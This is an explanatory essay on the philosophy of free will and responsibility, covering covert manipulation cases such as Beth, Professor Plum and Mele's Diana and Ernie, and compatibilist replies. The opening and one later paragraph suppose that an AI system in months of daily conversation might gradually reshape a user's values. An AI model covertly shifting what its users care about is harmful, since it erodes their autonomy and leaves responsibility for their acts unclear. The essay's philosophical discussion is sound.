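# Covert shaping of a person's values and the manipulation argument against compatibilism

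## Free will, determinism and control through a person's own desires

Philosophers disagree about whether people can deserve blame or praise for their acts if every act follows from causes already in place before they were born. Much of the recent debate concerns invented cases in which one person secretly changes what another person wants. The target acts on the new desire, approves of it and does not notice the change. Some philosophers argue that if the target is not to blame, then nobody is to blame in a world where earlier causes fix everything, because everybody's desires ultimately come from something they did not control. The cases also matter outside that debate, because an AI system that talks with someone every day for months might change what that person cares about, and it is unclear who would be responsible for what the person then does.

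Taylor Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* describes a simple case adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is a talented student with friends and hobbies. Her professor tries and fails to persuade her to give all her time to her studies, then has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her so that she cares more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side, decides to study, and offends the friends who expected her to come.

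The professor has plainly wronged Beth. It is harder to settle whether Beth has wronged her friends in a way that makes it fair to blame her. She has none of the usual excuses, since nobody threatened her, she had not forgotten the trip, and she was not in a trance. She thought about it and did what she most wanted to do, but she most wanted it because of the professor. Cyr reports that for this reason many people judge her not responsible, though some philosophers hold that she is.

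### Responsibility and determinism

Moral responsibility, as the term is used here, means deserving blame or praise for an act just because one did it, apart from any good that the blame or praise does. A teacher might scold a pupil purely to improve the pupil's behaviour, and the scolding could work whether or not the pupil deserved it. The word "responsible" can also refer to duties, as when a parent is responsible for a child, or to causes, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut. The philosopher Gregg Caruso, in a 2018 exchange quoted in Philosophics' *Physics of Free Will*, denies that anyone is ever responsible in the sense that would make us "truly deserving of blame and praise".

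Responsibility can also pass from one act to a later one. A driver may be so drunk that he has almost no control when he hits and kills a pedestrian, but people still blame him for the death because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers say that he is directly responsible for those choices and derivatively responsible for the death. Robert Kane (2019), in *Dimensions of Responsibility*, builds on this distinction by separating responsibility for expressing one's will in action from responsibility for having that will. By "will" he means a person's character, motives and purposes. If Beth had signed up for the brainwashing to improve her grades, her friends could trace the missed trip back to her own choice. In Cyr's story she made no such choice, so if she is responsible at all, she is directly responsible for deciding to study.

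Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In a deterministic world, Beth's weighing of reasons still produces her decision, but earlier events settled how the weighing would come out. In *Four Views on Free Will*, Fischer, Kane and colleagues point out that defining determinism does not make it true, just as defining a gryphon does not make gryphons real. They note that most physicists and philosophers think the universe is not deterministic. They still think the question is worth asking, partly because physicists may change their minds and partly because determinism might hold for objects larger than those of quantum mechanics, whatever happens at the smallest scale.

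Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. Neither view implies that people are responsible. Some incompatibilists, known as libertarians (unrelated to the political movement), think that people act freely and that determinism is therefore false. Other incompatibilists think that nobody is responsible for anything, and many of them think this holds even if determinism is false.

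The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two reasons to worry about determinism. The first is that determinism seems to take away alternatives. A law graduate choosing between a firm in Chicago and one in New York assumes that both are open to her, but if only one future is possible, only one of them ever was. The second is that if events long before her birth were enough to guarantee her choice, she does not seem to be its ultimate source. Cases like Beth's mainly raise the second worry. If the professor had installed the desire that kept Beth at her desk, her friends would not be much reassured to learn that she could, in some sense, have gone camping.

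### What compatibilists ask for

Thomas Hobbes gave the oldest and simplest compatibilist account of freedom in the seventeenth century. He held that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do. A prisoner in a locked cell is not free to leave, while someone in an unlocked room is. This distinction holds even if determinism is true, since people in a deterministic world often do what they want. But the account counts too many people as free. Someone having a psychotic hallucination may do what he wants with nothing in his way, yet hardly anyone would say that he acts of his own free will. Later compatibilists have therefore looked for a further feature that a person must have to act freely, and three proposals matter most here.

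Harry Frankfurt's account, from 1971, concerns a person's attitude to their own desires. People want to have some desires and to be rid of others. A man at dinner with his family may feel a strong urge to check his phone and wish that he did not. If he gives in, he acts on a desire he does not want to be moved by. Another man wants to go running before work and is glad that he wants it. On Frankfurt's account, an agent acts freely when the desire that moves him is one he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt tests the idea on a drug addict who is delighted with his addiction. On his view, as T. M. Scanlon explains it, this willing addict lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts from is one he wants, but he takes the drug freely and is morally responsible for doing so. So a person can be responsible for acting on a desire that would have moved him whatever he thought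 of it.

For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, responsibility depends instead on whether the process that leads to an act responds to reasons. Suppose that a shop assistant takes money from the till when nobody is looking. If she would have left it there on noticing a camera, or on learning that a colleague would lose his job over the missing cash, then she responds to reasons and is responsible for the theft. Someone with a compulsion to steal might take the money in either case. In *Selective Hard Compatibilism*, Paul Russell (2010) notes that views of this kind require an agent to be able both to recognise reasons and to turn them into decisions. He also points out that it is difficult to decide how demanding the standard should be. If responsible people had to follow good reasons every time, nobody could be blamed for ignoring one, but if following them now and then were enough, people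 too erratic to count as rational agents would qualify.

R. Jay Wallace starts from the practice of holding people to moral demands, with the resentment and indignation that come with it. He argues that this is fair only towards people who can grasp and apply moral reasons and govern their conduct by them. A four-year-old who tells a grieving neighbour that her husband was boring has hurt her, and may even have meant to be rude, but does not yet understand why the remark is cruel. An adult who says the same thing understands this, or could. Wallace's condition is narrower than a general sensitivity to reasons, because a person might respond very well to prices and penalties yet have no grasp of what others can fairly expect of her.

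Beth seems to meet all three conditions. She endorses her wish to study, and she weighs it against the trip. We can add that she would have gone straight to the campsite if a friend had had an accident there, or that she knows her friends have a fair complaint. The problem is that the three conditions, as stated, concern only what she is like when she decides. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares properties of this kind to weight, which does not depend on how a thing came to have it. A sunburn is different, because a similar burn with another cause is not a sunburn. Some compatibilists, including Fischer and Ravizza, think that responsibility is like the sunburn, and they add a condition about history. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an act be the agent's own. Frankfurt disagrees and holds that the origin of a desire is irrelevant.

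### Covert non-constraining control

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane calls the kind of control the professor has over Beth covert non-constraining control. It is covert because the person does not know about it, and non-constraining because it never gets in the way of anything she wants. The controller arranges her desires so that, by doing what she wants, she does what the controller planned.

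Coercion, by contrast, works against a person's will. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint would much rather keep it, knows whom to resent, and has the same values after the robbery as before. Hobbes's account easily covers his case, because the robber has put an obstacle between him and what he wants. It doesn't cover the professor's control of Beth, because the professor has put no obstacle in her way. If anything, Beth will feel freer than the robbed man, which makes the control harder to discover and resist.

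Frankfurt meant his account to improve on Hobbes's, but Fischer (2000), in *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, explains why Kane thinks it fails too. A neurosurgeon who could implant a desire could also implant the desire to have that desire, and all the other attitudes that Frankfurt's account requires. A dictator might do something similar to a population through brainwashing, hypnosis, conditioning or drugs. The subjects would be wholehearted about lives that someone else had designed for them.

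Kane illustrates control through a person's own desires with *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its designers condition the members from childhood to want what the community can provide, so hardly anyone there feels thwarted. Skinner meant the place to be attractive, but Kane finds the members' contentment troubling. Although they have ample freedom to do as they like, they lack free will, which he defines as the power to be the ultimate creator of one's own purposes. He argues that this power is incompatible with determinism.

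A compatibilist who relies on responsiveness to reasons has more room to reply. In his review, Fischer holds that when a hidden neurologist manipulates a brain, the process leading to the choice is not suitably responsive to reasons, whereas ordinary causes in a deterministic world can leave that responsiveness intact. This is persuasive for crude interventions. A hypnotised subject who acts on a trigger word and can attend to nothing else has plainly lost some of that responsiveness. But Russell describes a subtler controller, who leaves the person's rational capacities undamaged and controls how she exercises them on particular occasions, so checking whether those capacities work is not enough. Cyr's story does not settle which kind of control the neuroscientists have over Beth, although her careful deliberation suggests that her capacities survived.

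### Reprogramming and everyday manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the global manipulation found in writing on free will. Its opening example is of the ordinary kind. Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons, so he might make her feel guilty, nag her, charm her, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Global manipulation programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by extraordinary means such as brain engineering, supernatural intervention or a radical programme of indoctrination.

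These differ in how much they change and how they change it. A guilt trip usually gets Tonya to do one thing she would not otherwise have done, and leaves her caring about roughly what she cared about before. It may even depend on what she already cares about, since guilt does not move someone who does not mind letting people down. The professor changed what Beth cares about, which is what "value shaping" means here. Advertising is a disputed case. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons who instil in him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. If that were accurate, advertising would be a milder version of Beth's brainwashing. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising very seldom undermines anyone's autonomy, and Michael Phillips collected a large body of empirical evidence that its critics greatly overestimate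 its power.

Indoctrination can also remake most of a person's outlook with little more than ordinary talk, company and repetition. So it is not safe to assume that only exotic techniques can do what the professor did, or that conversation is too weak an influence to bear on responsibility. Philosophers have given these intermediate cases little attention. The same encyclopedia entry raises the question of whether Tonya is less free, and perhaps less responsible, when she gives in to one of Irving's tactics, and it names only two writers who have explored the connection with the free will cases.

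### Two questions

Beth's case raises a question about Beth herself and the general question of whether compatibilism is true. The manipulation argument is meant to show that compatibilism is false. Its premises are that Beth is not responsible and that she does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The best-known forms of the argument are Derk Pereboom's sequence of four cases and Mele's story of a goddess who designs a zygote.

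The other question is whether a person is to blame for acting on values that someone else has shaped and, if not, what about the shaping excuses her. Answering the general question does not settle this one. Libertarians and compatibilists can both excuse Beth while blaming most other people, and a compatibilist can also hold that she is responsible. Someone who thinks that nobody is ever responsible will excuse her, but for reasons that would apply equally if the professor had left her alone. Even Kane, who thinks that free will requires determinism to be false, grants in an essay on *Free Will* that people in a determined world would have good reason to prefer being free from covert control.

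The question about Beth is the one that applies most directly to AI. A user's values may drift over months of conversation with a system that never makes threats, never intervenes directly in the brain and may not intend anything. Whether that user is excused, as Beth is, depends on which feature of her case excuses her. If the user is excused, whether anyone else is to blame also depends on that feature.

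## The manipulation argument and its main cases

Stories like Beth's bear on determinism by way of an argument with two premises. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give its general form, which comes to this:

1. The manipulated person is not morally responsible for the act.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates the manipulated person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
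3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not morally responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

Many people accept the first premise once they hear a suitable story, whatever they think about determinism. The second, called the no-difference premise here, extends their judgment to everyone else if the world is deterministic, so a person who excuses Beth is under pressure to excuse her friends too. Both premises concern only direct responsibility.

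The manipulated person must also meet the conditions that compatibilists set for responsibility. If the neuroscientists had left Beth unable to respond to reasons, compatibilists would excuse her on their own principles, without weakening their view. Her case is a problem for Frankfurt's theory but not for Fischer and Ravizza's, which includes a condition about the person's history. An incompatibilist who wants to refute every compatibilist theory at once needs a case in which the manipulated person's history also meets that condition.

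Compatibilists who give a hard-line reply accept that the manipulated person is responsible, and so reject the first premise. Those who give a soft-line reply excuse the manipulated person but name something that sets him apart from ordinary people, and so reject the no-difference premise. De Marco and Cyr report a standing worry that whatever condition a soft-line compatibilist names, an incompatibilist can probably write a new story in which the manipulated person meets it.

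### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's version of the argument has four deterministic cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) quotes the cases as Pereboom wrote them in 2001 and lists the conditions that Plum is supposed to satisfy. Plum wants to be moved by his desire to kill White, and the desire is not irresistible. He would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish considerations were different. He can grasp moral reasons and usually follows them when he has little to gain by ignoring them. The killing is also in character, as David Hume required.

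In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain by remote control. In Pereboom's latest wording, they press a button just before he begins to reason about his situation. This produces a neural state that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, which they know will lead him to decide to kill White. If they had not pressed the button, he would not have been selfish enough to kill White.

In Case 2 the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to weigh reasons in a way that is often, though not always, selfish, but they cannot control him directly as an adult. Years later, he is in circumstances where this reasoning leads him to kill White.

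In Case 3, Plum's home and community, rather than neuroscientists, make him exactly as selfish as in the earlier cases by training him rigorously. The training began when he was too young to prevent or change it.

In Case 4 Plum grows up in normal circumstances. Nobody sets out to make him selfish, but the past and the laws of nature ensure that he becomes just as selfish as in the earlier cases and kills White after the same kind of deliberation.

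Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in Case 1, and he then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility. It seems irrelevant whether the neuroscientists act a moment before the decision or decades before it. Training a small child is a slower kind of programming, and a child has no more control over an ordinary upbringing than over a strict one. If we treat like cases alike, we should excuse Plum in Case 4 too. Michael McKenna, who takes the hard line, works through the cases in reverse, starting with an open mind about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4.

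A compatibilist can most obviously resist the argument at the step from Case 3 to Case 4, because other people shape or control Plum in the first three cases and nobody does in the last. William Lycan thought such victims trouble us precisely because they are someone else's puppets. Pereboom answers with a case in which a machine that formed spontaneously, without a designer, produces the same states in Plum as the neuroscientists did. Plum seems no more responsible than before. A compatibilist could excuse people whom either agents or machines manipulate, but Pereboom regards this rule as ad hoc because its only purpose would be to save compatibilism. Cases like this one, in which an accident replaces the manipulator, are natural-force cases.

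Pereboom then makes an inference to the best explanation. If three dinner guests fall ill and the mussels are the only thing all three ate, a doctor will infer that the mussels caused the illness and will worry about a fourth guest who ate them. Similarly, Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in Cases 1 to 3 is that a deterministic process, tracing back to factors beyond Plum's control, produced the killing. The same is true in Case 4, so Plum is not responsible there either. The two-premise form of the argument yields only the conclusion that people in a deterministic world are not responsible, while Pereboom's inference also gives a reason why.

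Pereboom's four-case argument infers that determinism best explains why the manipulated Plum is not responsible for killing White. This makes the argument easier to attack, because a critic can propose a different explanation or test the one it offers. Mele changed the cases so that there was a tiny chance that Plum would be incapacitated before he killed White. Plum's killing her is then no longer determined, yet he seems just as innocent, which casts doubt on determinism as the explanation.

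Matheson thinks that Pereboom does not need the inference, because once we see from the machine case that we would excuse Plum without any human manipulators, we have no reason left to treat Case 4 differently. This argument relies heavily on the machine case, though. A reader may well excuse a man whose brain a machine is operating, but the machine is still a difference between him and an ordinary person.

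In the 2001 wording of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Kristin Demetriou argued that Plum's earlier thoughts then play no part in causing his later ones, and that he is not really an agent when White dies. Pereboom revised the case in response, but Matheson thinks he could have kept the original wording. The neuroscientists might monitor Plum and add a push only where his own states would not be enough, as a friend sometimes has to keep nagging us to do what we have already agreed to do. Plum's earlier thoughts would still help cause his later ones, and the neuroscientists would still be in control.

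### Diana, Ernie and Bernie

When a manipulator interferes directly with someone's brain, compatibilists can reply that something has gone wrong inside the victim. Mele's zygote argument is designed to block that reply. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, all of which she knows, she works out that if she creates a zygote with a particular constitution in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man named Ernie, who will do something that brings the event about. She creates the zygote and never needs to intervene again. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, adds that Diana plans everything Ernie ever does, so that nobody can reply that he is responsible for his other actions.

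Ernie is mentally healthy and ideally self-controlled. He knows enough to deliberate about whatever concerns him, he deliberates reliably, and nobody forced any of his relevant attitudes on him. Mele doesn't specify the act, so suppose that Ernie is the treasurer of a hospice and steals from it. He thinks about the patients and his chances of getting caught, and judges it best to take the money.

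Beth's case is a mid-life case, because the professor overrides values she already holds as an adult. Ernie's is an original-design case, because Diana plans his whole life before it begins. He had no earlier values for her to override, and he came to care about things by growing up, as other people do. A compatibilist who excuses Beth because the professor bypassed her capacity to assess her own values cannot excuse Ernie on that ground. Mele doubts whether "manipulation" is the right word for Ernie's case, since Ernie did not exist when Diana acted. Kearns thinks nothing of substance depends on the word.

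Mele then compares Ernie with Bernie, who develops in another deterministic universe from an identical zygote that came into being in Mary at the same moment in the normal way. Nobody planned Bernie's life, but he lives exactly as Ernie does and also steals from the hospice. Neither man had any say about what caused his zygote, the rest of the universe at that time, or the laws of nature. A defender of the argument can therefore say that if Ernie is not responsible, being conceived normally rather than created by a goddess cannot make Bernie responsible. The conclusion of Mele's argument is that determinism precludes free action and moral responsibility.

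Mele does not fully endorse the argument. He is somewhat drawn to the claim that Ernie is not responsible, but not enough to accept it, and he describes himself as agnostic about compatibilism. One reason to hesitate is that Bernie looks like an ordinary embezzler. If nothing relevant separates the two men, a reader who is sure that Bernie is to blame has a reason to blame Ernie too.

### Whether determinism is what excuses Ernie

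An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mickelson (2015) argues that Mele's original version of the argument is invalid because it concludes that determinism "precludes" responsibility. Its premises are that Ernie is not responsible and that ordinary people in a deterministic universe do not differ from him in any significant way. These premises imply that ordinary people in such a universe are not responsible, but not that determinism is the reason. Similarly, nobody who owns a piano can run a mile in two minutes, but owning a piano is not the reason, since nobody without one can do it either.

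Mickelson uses "incompossibilism" for the claim that freedom and deterministic laws cannot exist together, and she reserves "incompatibilism" for the stronger claim that people under deterministic laws are unfree at least partly because of those laws. Most writers use "incompatibilism" more loosely, and the word originally referred to the weaker claim.

The distinction matters because Mickelson has an explanation of Ernie's lack of freedom that doesn't depend on determinism. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that to act freely, a person would have to be the ultimate origin of her own nature. She would have to create herself from nothing, which is impossible whether or not determinism is true. On this view, Ernie is unfree because of constitutive luck, which is luck in the makeup one has. Ernie got his makeup from Diana and Bernie got his from an ordinary conception, but neither man made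 himself. If Strawson is right, nobody is ever free, and determinism is not the reason.

Mickelson says that the argument needs a further premise, which she calls a diagnostic premise, to reach her stronger incompatibilism. This premise identifies the deterministic laws as the feature of the story that makes Ernie unfree. The argument also needs the claim that any normal deterministic life has the same feature. A defender of the diagnostic premise could borrow an independent argument for incompatibilism, but the story about Diana would then be unnecessary. The alternative is to argue that determinism explains Ernie's lack of freedom better than constitutive luck or anything else in the story. Mele's argument would then need an inference to the best explanation, as Pereboom's does.

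Mele's most recent version avoids the problem by concluding only that no human being who develops from a normal human zygote is responsible for anything in any possible deterministic world. Mickelson accepts that this version is valid. Matheson thinks incompatibilists never needed a stronger conclusion, because showing that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible, whatever the reason, is enough to refute compatibilists.

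On the usual definition of compatibilism, Matheson is right. The reason for excusing someone matters more when the question is whether that particular person is to blame. If constitutive luck excuses Ernie, it excuses all his neighbours equally, and what Diana did does not affect what he deserves.

### Reduced blame

Patrick Todd thinks that incompatibilists have been trying to prove more than they need to. A witness who sees Plum kill White, and knows nothing about any neuroscientists, might think that Plum's blameworthiness is seven out of ten. If she then learns that neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, the original argument requires her to lower that rating to zero, but Todd's version requires only that she lower it somewhat, say to six.

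De Marco and Cyr restate his argument with Ernie in place of Plum. Ernie's blame is mitigated, meaning that he deserves less of it than he would if Diana had played no part in his life. If so, then determinism by itself mitigates everyone's blame. And if determinism mitigates everyone's blame, compatibilism is false. Someone who thinks Ernie deserves a little blame would reject the first premise of the original argument but might accept all of this one.

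The last of these claims needs defending, because compatibilists hold only that people in a deterministic world can deserve blame, and someone who deserves six out of ten still deserves some. Todd defends it by saying that he cannot find anything about determinism that would reduce blame without removing it. If determinism is true, factors beyond our control account for our characters entirely. He argues that anyone who thinks blame decreases when such factors partly account for a character should think it disappears when they account for all of it. Appealing to lost alternatives doesn't help either, since determinism cannot plausibly take away some of our alternatives and leave the rest.

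Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney both reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism mitigates blame without giving up compatibilism. Tierney (2012), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, adds that Todd, by treating responsibility as a matter of degree, gives compatibilists a better answer to the original argument. They can agree that Plum deserves less blame than an ordinary murderer and suggest that people who excuse him completely have gone too far.

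Todd can still ask what about determinism lowers blame. A compatibilist might answer that, even in a deterministic world, people have more or less opportunity to examine and revise their characters. Opportunity does come in degrees, but it can't explain why Ernie would be less to blame than Bernie, because both had exactly the same amount. A compatibilist who lowers Ernie's blame but not Bernie's has rejected the no-difference premise and needs a soft-line reply.

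### Whether the manipulation does the work

Some critics think the argument fails in the step from the manipulated person to everyone else, whatever we decide about the manipulated person. Kearns starts by asking whether Diana's manipulation contributes to Ernie's lack of freedom. If manipulation and determinism together make Ernie unfree, then Bernie, who was not manipulated, lacks part of what makes Ernie unfree, and the no-difference premise is false.

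Perhaps the manipulation alone makes Ernie unfree. Kearns tests this by moving Ernie to an indeterministic universe, where he has a small chance of being incapacitated every few seconds but otherwise does everything Diana planned. If this Ernie still seems unfree, he is a poor match for Bernie, because the reason for treating the original Ernie and Bernie alike was that things beyond their control fixed everything they did.

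If the manipulation contributes nothing, we should still find Ernie unfree when it is left out or fails. Kearns offers several deterministic stories of this kind. In one, Diana miscalculates and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned. In another, Ernie discovers her plan and carries it out because he is grateful to her for creating him. In a third, he discovers it and rebels. Kearns expects only committed incompatibilists to think Ernie unfree in these stories.

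Todd answers that incompatibilists should agree that the manipulation does not make Ernie unfree. They use the manipulation to help people notice what does. It might reveal this the way a stain on a microscope slide makes a cell visible without creating it. Once an undecided person has judged that Ernie is unfree, the incompatibilist can point out that whatever makes him unfree would still be there if blind natural causes took Diana's place. Matheson (2018) discusses this answer at length in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*. He objects that if we judged Ernie unfree because of the manipulation, and then learn that the manipulation is irrelevant, we seem to have lost our reason for the judgment. Todd therefore needs an argument that manipulation is a reliable sign of something else that makes people unfree.

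Natural-force cases provide the evidence that Matheson thinks incompatibilists should offer. Mele describes Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, whose values psychologists replace while she sleeps with those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill a neighbour she has always found unpleasant, sees that it fits everything she now values, and kills him. De Marco and Cyr describe a natural-force version in which Natalie goes through the same change because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. If Natalie is as innocent as Sally, our judgment about Sally does not depend on the psychologists.

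This works better for mid-life cases than for Ernie's. Something drastic still happens to Natalie overnight if a storm replaces the psychologists, whereas replacing Diana with ordinary causes leaves Bernie, whom many people are willing to blame.

Kadri Vihvelin poses a dilemma about using our reaction to such victims as evidence. Suppose that we excuse Ernie because we see him as Diana's tool. If being her tool is a good reason to excuse him, it is also a relevant difference between him and Bernie. If it isn't a good reason, our reaction is not evidence about whether he is responsible. An incompatibilist could repeat Todd's answer, but it would have the same weakness here. Matheson answers instead that a compatibilist who accepts that a victim is innocent, although the victim meets every condition in the leading compatibilist theories, has accepted that those theories are incomplete. Matheson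 thinks that such a counterexample is enough to undermine compatibilism even if we can draw no conclusion about Bernie. That seems too strong, since a better compatibilist theory might supply what is missing, but Vihvelin's dilemma doesn't supply it.

### Manipulation without determinism

Matt King poses a dilemma for libertarians, who use the manipulation argument against compatibilists but believe that people in an undetermined world can be responsible. Victims of manipulation seem to be excused whether or not determinism is true, so King asks what reason a libertarian can give for excusing them. If the reason is peculiar to manipulation, it does not apply to ordinary people in a deterministic world, and the no-difference premise fails. If the reason is that the victim is not the true source of the act, the libertarian would have to define a source so that nobody in a deterministic world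 is one but some people in other worlds are. Compatibilists reject that definition, so she would be assuming what she set out to prove.

In reply, Cyr argues in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016) that an incompatibilist need not defend the judgment about the victim, because people make it when they hear the story and the argument can start from there. King objects that a libertarian who does this is open to a parallel argument about a victim in an undetermined world. Cyr denies that the parallel argument can extend the judgment from that victim to everyone in every undetermined world, as it would have to. Things beyond their control settle everything that Ernie and Bernie do, but a victim in an undetermined world need not have anything comparable in common with the other people there.

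A single case of this kind can still be a problem for libertarians. In a story adapted from Mele, De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who was as kind as Sally until manipulators changed her values in the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Her world is undetermined, and until the moment she decides, she could choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter. The past and the laws of nature left her real alternatives, as libertarians require, but she seems no more responsible than Sally.

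A libertarian might reply that both of Paru's choices were murders, and that she could never have decided to spare the twins. Or he might say that the manipulators gave her values that are not her own, although a compatibilist can say the same about Sally. To block such replies, Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2020), moves Diana to an undetermined world. She creates Ernie with a plan for his life and steers him covertly, at one point making him ill so that he misses the party where he would have met the love of his life. She is ready to destroy him if he departs from the plan. Ernie also makes undetermined choices between morality and self-interest, as Kane's libertarian theory requires. Every choice happens to go the way Diana wants.

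Cyr does not find it obvious that this Ernie is innocent. He argues that anyone who excuses the original Ernie has no principled ground for blaming this one, so libertarians have no advantage over compatibilists here. If he is right, the argument divides people who think that anyone is ever responsible from people who think that nobody is, which would suit incompatibilists who are sceptics about responsibility. Neal Tognazzini suggests that libertarians are worried about a person being at someone else's mercy, and that this would be just as worrying if the manipulator could make the act only 99 per cent probable. This would explain why a libertarian would excuse Ernie in both worlds. But it makes it harder to see why she should not blame Bernie, who is at nobody's mercy, unless she thinks that the past and the laws of nature can take a manipulator's place.

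Paru's case counts against Pereboom's claim that determinism best explains why we excuse Plum, since we seem to excuse her without it. But it does not show that people can be responsible if determinism is true. A person can have more than one excuse, as when a child breaks a vase while sleepwalking and is excused both by age and by being asleep. Likewise, an incompatibilist can hold that manipulation excuses Paru and that determinism would excuse anyone.

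### Prediction

Diana's plan depends on her knowing what Ernie will do in thirty years. Philosophers have often assumed that if determinism is true, a being who knew the laws and the present state of the universe could work out the whole future. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), argue that this assumption is false in a universe with laws like ours, because no information travels faster than light.

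They illustrate the point with a line of 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall and then switch on a "Happy New Year" sign. A solar flare leaves the sun just as the first domino topples. Its radiation reaches the Earth about 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. Determinism may be true, but nobody standing beside the first domino could have known about the flare. Diana's plan takes thirty years, so anything that happens within about thirty light years could interfere with it. A distant civilisation might send a message as she is assembling the zygote, and the man she has designed to steal a wallet might stay at home to watch news of its arrival.

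Deery and Nahmias conclude that the argument shows at most that people would be unfree in a deterministic world where perfect prediction is possible. Even if our world is deterministic, perfect prediction is not possible in it.

Incompatibilists could reply that Diana might be lucky, with nothing from outside her view happening to upset her plan. Deery and Nahmias answer that a manipulator who cannot know the outcome does not control it, and that people will be much less inclined to excuse her victim. Incompatibilists could also place Diana outside the physical universe. Deery and Nahmias object that it is then unclear how she could act on the universe, and that the story would be about a special kind of god in addition to determinism. Diana would not need a long-range forecast if she watched Ernie all his life and corrected him whenever he strayed. But Ernie would then no longer resemble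 Bernie, because ordinary causes do not watch anyone or correct deviations.

Pereboom answers that the stories need only make determinism vivid, and incompatibilists seem to have the stronger position here. A thought experiment can isolate a feature of our world even if it relies on something impossible in our world. The light-speed limit makes Bernie's theft impossible to foresee, but it gives him no more control over it, and incompatibilists are worried about control. The objection also has little force against the latest version of Case 1, where the neuroscientists act just before Plum starts to reason and need to predict only a short way ahead.

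The limit is a bigger problem for an argument that relies on Diana's confidence. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why she is not nervous if she has really given Ernie free will, since he might not use it as she would like. He takes her calm as a sign that Ernie could not have done otherwise. But in a universe like ours, she would have reason to be nervous even if determinism were true, because events too far away for her to know about could later affect what Ernie does.

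Most manipulators don't need that kind of certainty. Beth's professor only had to make it likely that she would study, and her friends would have the same doubts about blaming her if his methods worked only nine times out of ten.

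## Whether the manipulated person is responsible after all

### Only present psychology counts

A compatibilist who gives a hard-line reply has to say that Plum deserves blame for killing White even though neuroscientists pressed a button to make him more selfish. Frankfurt takes this view of nearly every manipulated person. As De Marco and Cyr explain it, he holds that only a person's mental states around the time he acts bear on whether he acts freely, so it makes no difference how he came to have them. Frankfurt wrote in 2002 that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for the choices that followed from it. He argues that circumstances outside our control form all of us. If that does not excuse a man whose family made him greedy, Frankfurt sees no reason why it should excuse a man whom a neuroscientist made greedy.

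Philosophers call this view structuralism, because it makes responsibility depend only on how a person's psychology is structured when he acts. Historicists, including Mele, Fischer and Ravizza, hold instead that two people with the same psychology can differ in responsibility because of how they came to have it. The dispute concerns only direct responsibility, so a structuralist can still blame a drunk driver who chose to drink and excuse one whom kidnappers forced to drink.

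Andrew Khoury gives a more general argument for the hard line, which *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024) quotes and then argues against. Compatibilists believe that some deterministic process is enough to make a person responsible, and a manipulator could presumably set off that same process. If so, the person is responsible whether a neuroscientist or the weather started it. This works well against a compatibilist who asks only about present psychology. A historicist can answer that the process has to include the right kind of past, which a manipulator who intervenes in mid-life cannot supply. That answer is harder to give about Ernie, who grew up in the usual way.

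### Reasoning from the ordinary case

McKenna agrees with Pereboom that the four cases do not differ in any relevant way, but he begins with the ordinary Plum of Case 4 and asks the reader to think about him in detail. This Plum had a normal moral upbringing and can feel remorse, mixed feelings or pride about killing White. According to McKenna, someone undecided about determinism has no decisive reason to say that this man is innocent, so she should be agnostic. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should also be agnostic about the stimulated Plum of Case 1. McKenna counts this as a win for compatibilists because Pereboom is the one presenting an argument, and an argument fails if an open-minded person has no reason to accept its first premise.

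Pereboom replies that we think of ordinary people as free partly because we do not see what causes their decisions. He designed the cases to reveal these causes. If he is right, someone who is agnostic about Case 4 has not yet considered all the evidence. Suppose a walker cannot tell whether her mushroom is poisonous, but knows that another of the same species has just made her friend ill. Her uncertainty about her own mushroom is no reason to doubt that her friend's was poisonous.

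So McKenna needs a reason to distrust our confidence that the stimulated Plum is innocent. He says that our intuitions about responsibility developed alongside our ordinary practices of praising and blaming, and that we should not expect them to give clear results in extremely different circumstances. That is a fair worry about a man whose neurons someone else stimulates by pressing a button. It is less persuasive about Case 3, in which strict training by Plum's family and neighbours makes him selfish, because people have long had to decide how much to blame someone with a bad upbringing.

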